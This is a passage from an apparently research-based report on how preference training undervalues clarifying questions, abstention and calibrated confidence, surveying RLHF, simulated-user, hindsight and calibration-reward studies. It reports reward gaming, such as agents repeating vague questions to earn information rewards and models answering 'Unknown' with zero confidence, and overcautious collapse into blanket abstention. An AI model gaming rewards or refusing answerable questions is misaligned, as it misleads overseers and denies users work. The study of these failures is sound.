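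The method also doesn't protect people who have no vote. Everyone who asks how to unlock the phone prefers full instructions, so there is no disagreement for the model to penalize.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers gentler rules for choosing among several candidate answers without retraining the model. One subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average score, and another rejects answers whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit. The first rule also needs care, because when the question is worth half a point, subtracting just 4% of the standard deviation is enough to pick the question over the better direct answer.

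Zou and colleagues point out that the average value of a divisive answer is harder to estimate from a few ratings. This is a good statistical reason for some caution, but it weakens as ratings accumulate, and the penalty should shrink with it. They also warn that disagreement is only a proxy for risk. Few datasets contain several ratings of each answer, so in practice they estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's score changes when they alter the input slightly.

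Predicted disagreement may be more useful for deciding when to ask a clarifying question than for penalizing answers. If the predicted scores for a direct answer form two peaks, the request may well have two meanings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that two-peaked predictions are more common where human raters are polarized. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a wide spread as a sign of an ambiguous comparison. But *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, and the models often underestimated disagreement in the cases that matter most, where people held opposing views.

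## Does it help to judge answers by what happens later?

Raters can't judge how much better an answer is if they don't know what it leads to. A developer can wait to ask which answer was better until the user has replied to a clarifying question or bought the recommended product. In Herlihy and colleagues' formal account, ordinary RLHF maximizes the value raters assign to the next reply, while a good assistant would maximize the user's utility over the whole conversation, including the effort of reading and responding.

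Real outcomes are slow and costly to collect, so researchers have mostly used language models to simulate them.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi call their labels "double-turn" because the judgment comes after the model's second reply. They designed the method for people but tested it with simulated users. Their data consisted of factual questions with several accepted answers, such as who the highest-paid football player is, where the answer depends on which sport is meant. Each accepted answer represented one simulated user.

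The model first writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user wants a particular answer and replies to every question accordingly, and the model then gives its final answer. In each pair of candidates, the winner is the one that gives more users the answer they wanted, and ties go to the direct answer. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The table gives results on 1,960 test questions. Answer F1 measures how well the model's final answers match the set of answers users wanted, with 100 as a perfect score.

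| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model rated questions poorly. Training with it helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the other two. The models in the last three rows always ask a question, so this comparison only shows the effect on which question they ask, not whether single-turn labels suppress asking. The double-turn labels also had an advantage because they reward nearly the same thing the test measures.

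The simulated users may have made asking look more useful than it is. On unambiguous questions, which had only one accepted answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Unlike a person who really wants to know the answer, the simulated user already knows it and may hint at it, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained it.

A separate model could choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. After double-turn training, the Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions, up from 12% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Llama 3 went from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Labels based on outcomes can therefore teach a model to ask more often, but the models' choices of when to ask were only somewhat better than chance. The Llama 2 version was right about when to answer directly 61.9% of the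 time, compared with 55.4% for a policy that answered directly just as often but at random. The gains for the other two models were about four points.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to any kind of reply. To score one reply, they have a simulated user with a hidden goal continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times and average the results:

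reward = task score − length penalty + engagement score

The task score compares the final result with a correct solution or a reference document. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

One of their examples shows the reversal that the theory predicts. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks what the user needs. An AI judge that saw only the two replies rated the program as more helpful. Both replies got a task score of zero, because the program was wrong and the question wasn't yet a solution. Once the reward covered two simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

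When Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way, the best version for each task scored an average of 18.5% higher in simulated conversations than the same base model prompted to ask questions. Scores were still low. The trained model solved 16.5% of math problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a set of reading questions that it had not trained on. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If more than about two thirds of requests are clear, most of the added requests for clarification would be needless.

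In the human study, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the base model or the prompted model. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users finished 10.4% sooner than those with the base model and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. This is good evidence that training on simulated conversations can help real users. But everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, which suits an assistant built for long conversations. At least one participant also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

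### Showing raters the consequences

A clarifying question helps within the conversation, but a false claim may cause harm after it ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "hindsight simulation". In the paper's main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper can't.

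A simulated shopper talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy, if anything. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as the TV turning out not to have 8K. The shopper chooses the store that gave better service only after this simulation, and DPO or PPO trains the chatbot on 10,000 such choices. The simulated outcome depends on the product's real features, so the chatbot can't improve it with a false claim.

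The researchers then tested two Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people. The value of a person's choice was −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on verdicts right after the chat | Trained on verdicts after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
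| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A vote at the end of the chat would probably have been close to even, although one chatbot's advice was much worse.

Part of the difference is that judging answers in hindsight rewarded admitting ignorance, which is close to abstaining. In one published example, the store's records don't specify whether the cheapest TV can play 3D movies. The chatbot trained on immediate verdicts told the shopper that the TV could, while the one trained with hindsight said this wasn't specified and recommended another TV.

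Judging in hindsight was easy in this setting because each shopper had a clear requirement and the simulation had the facts. Language models also supplied all the training verdicts. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated shopper always chose the same store as the majority of 30 people. That is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

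### Hindsight doesn't measure the stakes

Judging answers by what happens later addresses two of the reasons comparisons undervalue good behavior. A clarifying question gets credit for the answer it leads to, and errors that raters couldn't have noticed at first can be seen. Rare, large losses remain a problem unless the later verdicts also record how large each loss is.

In the folder case, users could already predict fairly well where each reply would lead, so the direct answer would still win 70–30 if they voted after seeing the outcomes. The table compares three ways to turn the same outcomes into a label, first when the question is worth 7 points to everyone and then when it is worth half a point.

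| Label | Question worth 7 | Question worth ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Each user votes after the outcome | Direct answer wins 70–30 | Direct answer wins 70–30 |
| The reply that gets more users the right result wins | Question wins, 100% to 70% | Question wins, 100% to 70% |
| Outcome values, averaged over users | Question leads by 6 | Direct answer leads by 0.5 |

Only averaging selects the better policy in both cases. Liang and colleagues use votes like those in the first row. Zhang, Knox and Choi use the rule in the second row, which protects the minority because it counts everyone's result before picking a winner. But the rule considers the downside of asking only to break a tie, so asking would win even if 99% of users wanted to delete their files.

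CollabLLM produces numerical rewards, so in principle it could get both cases right, depending on the training algorithm. Each simulated user has one goal, and in 70% of conversations about the folder that goal would be to delete it. If the folder values served as rewards, the direct answer would score 10 in those conversations and the question would score 7. DPO uses only which reply scored higher, so 70% of its pairs would favor the direct answer. PPO uses the scores themselves, which average 1 for the direct answer and 7 for the question, so it would favor the question. Even with PPO, the reward scale has to be wide enough to reflect the size of a loss. CollabLLM's task score has a fixed range, so losing a folder of irreplaceable files would score no lower than any other complete failure.

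Hindsight doesn't help with calibration either. Graders with an answer key already have perfect hindsight, and they still prefer "certain" to "70% sure" in most comparisons. Hindsight also doesn't automatically protect other people. The man who wanted to spy on his former partner would be just as pleased with the phone instructions after using them. A simulation could include what happens to her, but the developer would have to decide to count it.

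### How realistic are simulated users?

If simulated users always have the most common goal, none of them ever loses files and asking never helps. Simulated users can also be too cooperative.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people sent to chatbots.

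Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulator. But when 283 people compared it with the untrained version, it won only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Participants picked the better reply at each turn, so the study measured immediate preference and could itself have undervalued a good question.

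Simulated customers differ a lot from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent serving them. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be more polite, complain less and give more details at once, so an agent trained with them would have less reason to ask for missing information.

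A developer's outcome measure is also worth checking, because training on it will reward whatever it gets wrong. In the same study, an automatic test compared the final booking or order with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have overlooked an error, but the test was also too strict in places.

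Some groups of users are harder to simulate than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. If a simulation leaves out the people who have the most to lose, training can't account for their losses.

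A simulated user that gives poor replies can even train an agent to ask fewer questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a clarifying question when the user's reply provides useful evidence about the right answer. An agent trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests, while one trained with a small Qwen model asked on 46%. In a manual check of eight cases, the small model's reply matched what the user wanted only once, so good questions often went unrewarded. A somewhat larger Qwen model got all eight right, and the agent trained with it asked on 86% of ambiguous requests. The simulator therefore doesn't need to be the best available model, as long as it answers the agent's questions.

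### Asking too much or too little

Rewarding an agent for gaining information can teach it to prolong a conversation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports this from early experiments, in which the agent was rewarded for what it learned from a simulated user. The user was cooperative and revealed a little more whenever the agent asked. The agent soon learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" This earned high rewards in training, but it produced unnatural loops, and the agent failed on tasks that required precise questions.

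CollabLLM's length penalty only partly guards against this. For math and coding, the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, so text beyond that adds no further penalty. The rubric for engagement also gives top marks to an assistant that asks all relevant questions, whether or not the replies improve the result. Still, the trained model's conversations became shorter, so the other terms seem to have limited this incentive. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to ask about a user's aims before it researches a long report, has a simpler safeguard. It allows at most nine rounds of questions and checks whether each question repeats an earlier one.

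Other agents stop asking questions too soon. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), agents had to work out which object a user meant, which could take several questions. When three were necessary, an agent trained only on sample dialogues both asked exactly three and then answered correctly in 48% of cases. Agents trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods did so in 25% and 20% of cases, although a third method reached 56%. Rewarding later results therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns how long to keep asking.

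An agent can also work out whether a question is worthwhile before asking it, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do once it knows the reply. In the folder case, an agent that knew what each user meant could give everyone a result worth 10 points, compared with an average of 1 from guessing, so the information is worth 9. If asking takes away 3 points, the net gain is 6 and the agent should ask. If asking takes away 9.5 points, the net loss is half a point and the agent should guess.

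This calculation gets both cases right without anyone voting on the question. But the agent needs good estimates of how likely each meaning is and how bad a wrong guess would be.

### Long simulations and slow outcomes

An ordinary reward model scores a reply in one step. With CollabLLM's settings, this can take three simulated continuations of two turns each, or up to 12 messages, plus the judge's ratings. Wu and colleagues found that looking further ahead generally helped, but chose two turns to limit computation.

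When losses are rare, this takes many more simulations. In the email case, asking for confirmation prevents a mistake in 2% of messages. Three simulated continuations would contain no mistake 94% of the time, and asking would then seem to have no benefit. A developer would need about 150 continuations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. As with outcome tests, starting from situations in which mistakes have happened before would reduce the number needed.

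Outcomes that take months are harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how raters choose, the more steps the simulation covers, the closer verdicts come to those of a rater who sees every consequence. If each step matters γ times as much as the one before, the consequences still unseen after N steps make up at most a share γ^(N+1) of everything that could be at stake. With γ = 0.9, 28 steps bring that share below 5%. With γ = 0.99, which gives distant consequences much more weight, it takes about 300.

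The experiments described here don't look that far ahead. RLHS includes a chatbot that recommends online courses, but the outcome measured is whether the course has the features the student wanted and how much it costs, not whether it leads to a job. To learn that, a developer would have to follow up with real students. By then the developer may have replaced the chatbot, and many things besides its advice will have affected who found work.

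Records of past conversations take less work to use than long simulations or follow-up surveys. Herlihy and colleagues propose using them to learn when to prompt a chatbot to ask for clarification, without retraining the model. Such records can show that a user had to correct a wrong guess two messages later, but not that the user discovered the missing files the following spring.

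## Can rewards for calibration and written rules protect these behaviors?

If a developer already has the answer to a trivia question or a math problem, a program can grade each reply as soon as the model writes it. The developer can then decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, and nobody has to vote on whether admitting ignorance was better than guessing.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

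p − λ(1 − p)

The average score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 by answering, so it does better to abstain. With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%. With λ = 0, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Comparisons by graders with an answer key work like λ = 1, so the threshold stays at 50% however harmful a wrong answer is.

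### Stating the penalty in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models set λ to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader whose rubric may score "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

They also argue that a model will make some errors if nothing teaches it to abstain. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers could later train the model to abstain on those birthdays, but they have little reason to if they compete on tests that only grade answers as right or wrong.

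Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. For any confidence threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula solved for λ. When the penalty is stated, one model can adapt to it and do best under every penalty, whereas a hidden penalty favors a bold model at some values and a cautious model at others. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this, because good results on a separate hallucination test matter little when every other test rewards guessing.

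Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't work well if the model was trained without one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and their behavior hardly changed as the penalty rose. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, compared with zero if it never answers.

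### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They trained separate copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. Copies trained with penalties from 1 to 10 mostly learned when to abstain. They abstained on roughly 5% to 15% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

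They repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model on competition math.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained or gave no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% |

The mild penalty nearly halved the errors but lost one right answer in a hundred. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about 25 more right answers per hundred and prevents only 3.5 more errors, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

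*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 on factual questions and compared it with other kinds of training. The table shows average results across four sets of questions for a Llama 3.1 8B model that was given search results.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | about 0% |
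| Reward with neutral abstention (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37% |

In these experiments, RLHF barely changed how often the model abstained, while the right-or-wrong reward, which treated "I don't know" as an error, eliminated abstention. When the model had no search results, RLHF even raised its abstention rate from 15% to 22%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, and concluded that this made the model abstain too much. On one of the four question sets, it cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% but also cut right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. This lowered the model's score because their scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If wrong answers counted twice as much, the more cautious model would score higher. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate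 rewards for abstaining reduced errors without severe losses elsewhere, particularly in larger models.

Ideally a developer would train one model that adapts to whatever penalty the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in each prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used an instruction much like Kalai's in its training prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a new method for the same purpose, reports that a model trained that way didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds.

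### When a model stops answering

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering. In the logic-puzzle experiments, the copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

*KARL* (2026) explains why a model may not recover. Common training algorithms sample several replies to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Early in training, a weak model's replies are often a mix of errors and abstentions, so the algorithm reinforces the abstentions. Once every reply in a group abstains, they all get the same score, and the algorithm can't learn from them. *KARL* reports this collapse even with a penalty of 1.

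Training a model by imitation can also make it abstain on almost every question. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the label to "I don't know" if the model never got it right, and fine-tuned the model to imitate these labels. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems it hadn't trained on, the model abstained 91% of the time and got 2% right, compared with 83% for the original model. TruthRL's model abstained on 3% of the same problems and got 85% right.

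Abstaining does less harm when another model or a person can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each math problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a bolder one whenever it abstained. When they left out the model trained without a penalty, this chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using about one and a half attempts per problem. It gave almost as many right answers as the boldest model, with far fewer errors. An assistant could pass difficult questions to a human expert in the same way.

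### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that abstains when it is unsure has to apply a confidence threshold that somebody chose. If it states its confidence instead, each user can apply their own threshold. When an answer is marked "70% sure", someone settling a bar bet can rely on it, and someone checking a drug dose can look up the dose.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

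correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most on average by stating q = p, its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When p is 70%, stating 70% earns an average of 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Claiming certainty still wins 70 of 100 comparisons, but its average reward is lower because it loses the other 30 by larger margins.

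Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
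| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, which ordinary training had increased. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, so most of RLCR's gain came from the reward.

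A model can hedge every answer equally and still have a low calibration error. If it is right 62% of the time, it could say "62% sure" after every answer and have no calibration error. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21, only slightly better. RLCR scored 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones and ordinary training scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLCR's stated confidence was useful, but it was often a poor guide to any particular answer. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

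The formula works only if the two terms have the right weights. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. If the penalty counts double, the average reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores higher by giving up on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found both effects in a small Qwen model. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

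| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Models trained with badly weighted rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. The double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems, even on easy questions, but did little damage on another. A developer therefore can't rely on a single test to catch the problem.

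Tan and colleagues also describe a family of rewards that all favor honesty but differ in whether they penalize slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence more. Trained models mostly erred in the direction the theory predicts. A developer could use such a reward to make a medical assistant err toward doubt. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on RLCR's reward, adding a measure of confidence in the reasoning.

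Training directly on the penalty for errors may teach models when to abstain better than training on confidence does. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their math models, which were trained to abstain, with an RLCR-style model that abstained whenever its stated confidence was too low. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain did better when errors were penalized.

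### Correcting confidence inside RLHF

Most conversations have no answer key, so Leng and colleagues use the reward model's score as a rough substitute for correctness. Besides retraining the reward model, they tried a method that leaves it unchanged. This method removes the stated confidence from a reply, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average. High confidence earns extra reward if the score is above the average, and low confidence does if it is below.

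Averaged over the same 12 tests of Llama 3 8B as before, calibration error was 27 points with this method, 35 with ordinary PPO and 40 with PPO that prompted for confidence but had no correction. Scores on two tests of general chat ability were slightly lower than with ordinary PPO. An error of 27 points is still large. The method can also only teach the model to be confident in answers the reward model scores highly, so if raters like a fluent falsehood, the correction will reward confidence in it.

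Another option is to remove the reward model's bias against hedges. After Fein and colleagues did this, reward models favored the plain version of an answer when they had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version when they had ranked a wrong answer first.

### Why these rewards need answers that can be checked

A model trained with an unreliable grader learns to predict the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and an AI grader accepts half of its wrong answers because they sound plausible. The grader then marks 85% of its answers as right, and RLCR trains it to say it is 85% sure. With λ = 4, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure, but this grader makes answering worthwhile from 60%.

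Graders do much better when they have the correct answer. Wei and colleagues had three AI models grade the same TruthRL answers against known answers, and each model judged between 18% and 20% of the answers to be wrong. A biography or a business plan has no answer key, and it may contain twenty claims, two of them false. Kalai and colleagues suggest grading such answers by degree of error, but their own scoring has only three outcomes and treats every error as equally serious, even though a wrong dosage is more serious than a wrong middle name.

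Clarifying questions fit even less well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their theory leaves out such cases because the prompt and the answer don't show whether the answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues also leave open what a model should do when a question can't be answered from the information given. It could say so with full confidence, or guess with confidence near zero. An accuracy score can't settle which is better, so a developer needs a written rule to decide.

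### Rules decided once for many cases

A written rule might be "Ask when two readings of a request would lead to different actions." People debating this rule can consider all the cases it covers and weigh a small disadvantage in most of them against a large loss in a few. In the folder case, following the rule is worth 7 points on average and guessing is worth 1.

The same exercise can show where a rule is too broad. When more than 90% of users want to delete their files, guessing is better on average, so the rule needs an exception for requests where one reading is that likely.

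Developers can turn written standards into rewards by using a rubric, a checklist that a grader, usually an AI model, uses to score each answer. They can also use a constitution, which is a broader set of principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers then use those judgments in training much as they would use human ones. Developers can also teach human raters to apply the standard.

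The last two methods still produce comparisons, but raters must vote for the response that follows the rule instead of the one they prefer. A rater who wants the folder deleted must now mark the clarifying question as the winner. If every rater complied, the question would win all its comparisons with the direct answer instead of 30%. If only a share k of raters follow the rule and the rest vote as before, the question wins k + 0.3(1 − k) of the votes, which is a majority once k passes about 29%.

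A bad rule would produce the same votes. If the question were worth only half a point, raters who followed the rule would still vote for it every time. The votes no longer show whether asking is a good idea, so the developer has to find that out before writing the rule, for instance with the outcome tests described earlier.

### Do rules change behavior?

Instructions to raters can have a large effect, as the difference between Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness reward models showed. A developer can also select raters who already share its standard, as OpenAI did in 2022.

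The best evidence that a written policy can change a trained model comes from refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which depends on a written policy, made replies safer and more helpful. The evidence on whether constitutions reduce false claims is harder to interpret. Kalai and colleagues list AI feedback based on a constitution among the methods shown to reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but they also list ordinary RLHF and DPO, so the written principles may not be the cause.

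Wei and colleagues tested something close to a fixed rule for abstention. They rewarded "I don't know" on every question the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, and penalized any other reply. The table shows right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the four question sets.

| Reward on other questions | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 4.5 | 11.7 |
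| Neutral abstention | 25.6 | 23.2 |

The rule helped a model that otherwise had no reason to abstain. It slightly hurt one that was already learning when to abstain, probably because the list of hopeless questions was fixed while the model kept improving. By the end, the rule penalized some answers the model had learned to get right.

Clarifying questions are harder to control with instructions alone. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask them as a trained therapist would, its questions were still badly timed. Training a model on a rule might work better than prompting it, as it did for abstention. The grader would need more than the wording of the question, because a model can satisfy "asks about ambiguity" by asking about something trivial.

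A human rater also can't apply the rule "hedge when you are less than 80% sure" by reading one answer, since the answer doesn't show how often the model is right on similar questions. A developer could show raters the model's accuracy on such questions beside each pair. A rater who saw that the model gets 60% of them right would have a reason to choose the hedged version even when the answer happened to be correct.

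### How rules fail

A rubric that gives a point for "expresses uncertainty" will train a model to express uncertainty everywhere. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 99% chance of being right and the rest have a 41% chance. If the model reports 70% confidence every time, it earns every rubric point. RLCR's reward would average 0.49 for that policy and 0.57 for reporting the true figures, so it penalizes needless doubt as well as false confidence. A rubric can do the same only if it also deducts points for hedging on answers the model reliably gets right.

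AI graders may also have biases that affect how they apply a written rule. The rule itself can undervalue abstention, as WildBench's rubric does. Even a well-written rule needs a grader that follows it, and the AI judge that favored a needless refusal did so despite its instructions. Developers can test a grader before using it by adding hedges to answers known to be right or wrong, or removing them, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models.

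Later training can also undo the gain. Suppose a developer uses λ = 4 to train a model to abstain 99% of the time on questions where its guesses are right 70% of the time. The developer then runs RLHF with informed graders who compare guesses with abstentions. The guess wins 70% of those comparisons, so with β = 0.1 the exact solution lowers the abstention rate to about 2%. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a final round of right-or-wrong rewards would also reduce abstention.

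Training on the penalty last would avoid this, but it could weaken what the model learned from the comparisons. The developer could instead include some questions scored with the penalty in every round, or relabel the comparisons that the rule covers. If the developer labels abstention as the winner on all questions below the 80% threshold, the same round of RLHF strengthens the behavior it would otherwise have removed.
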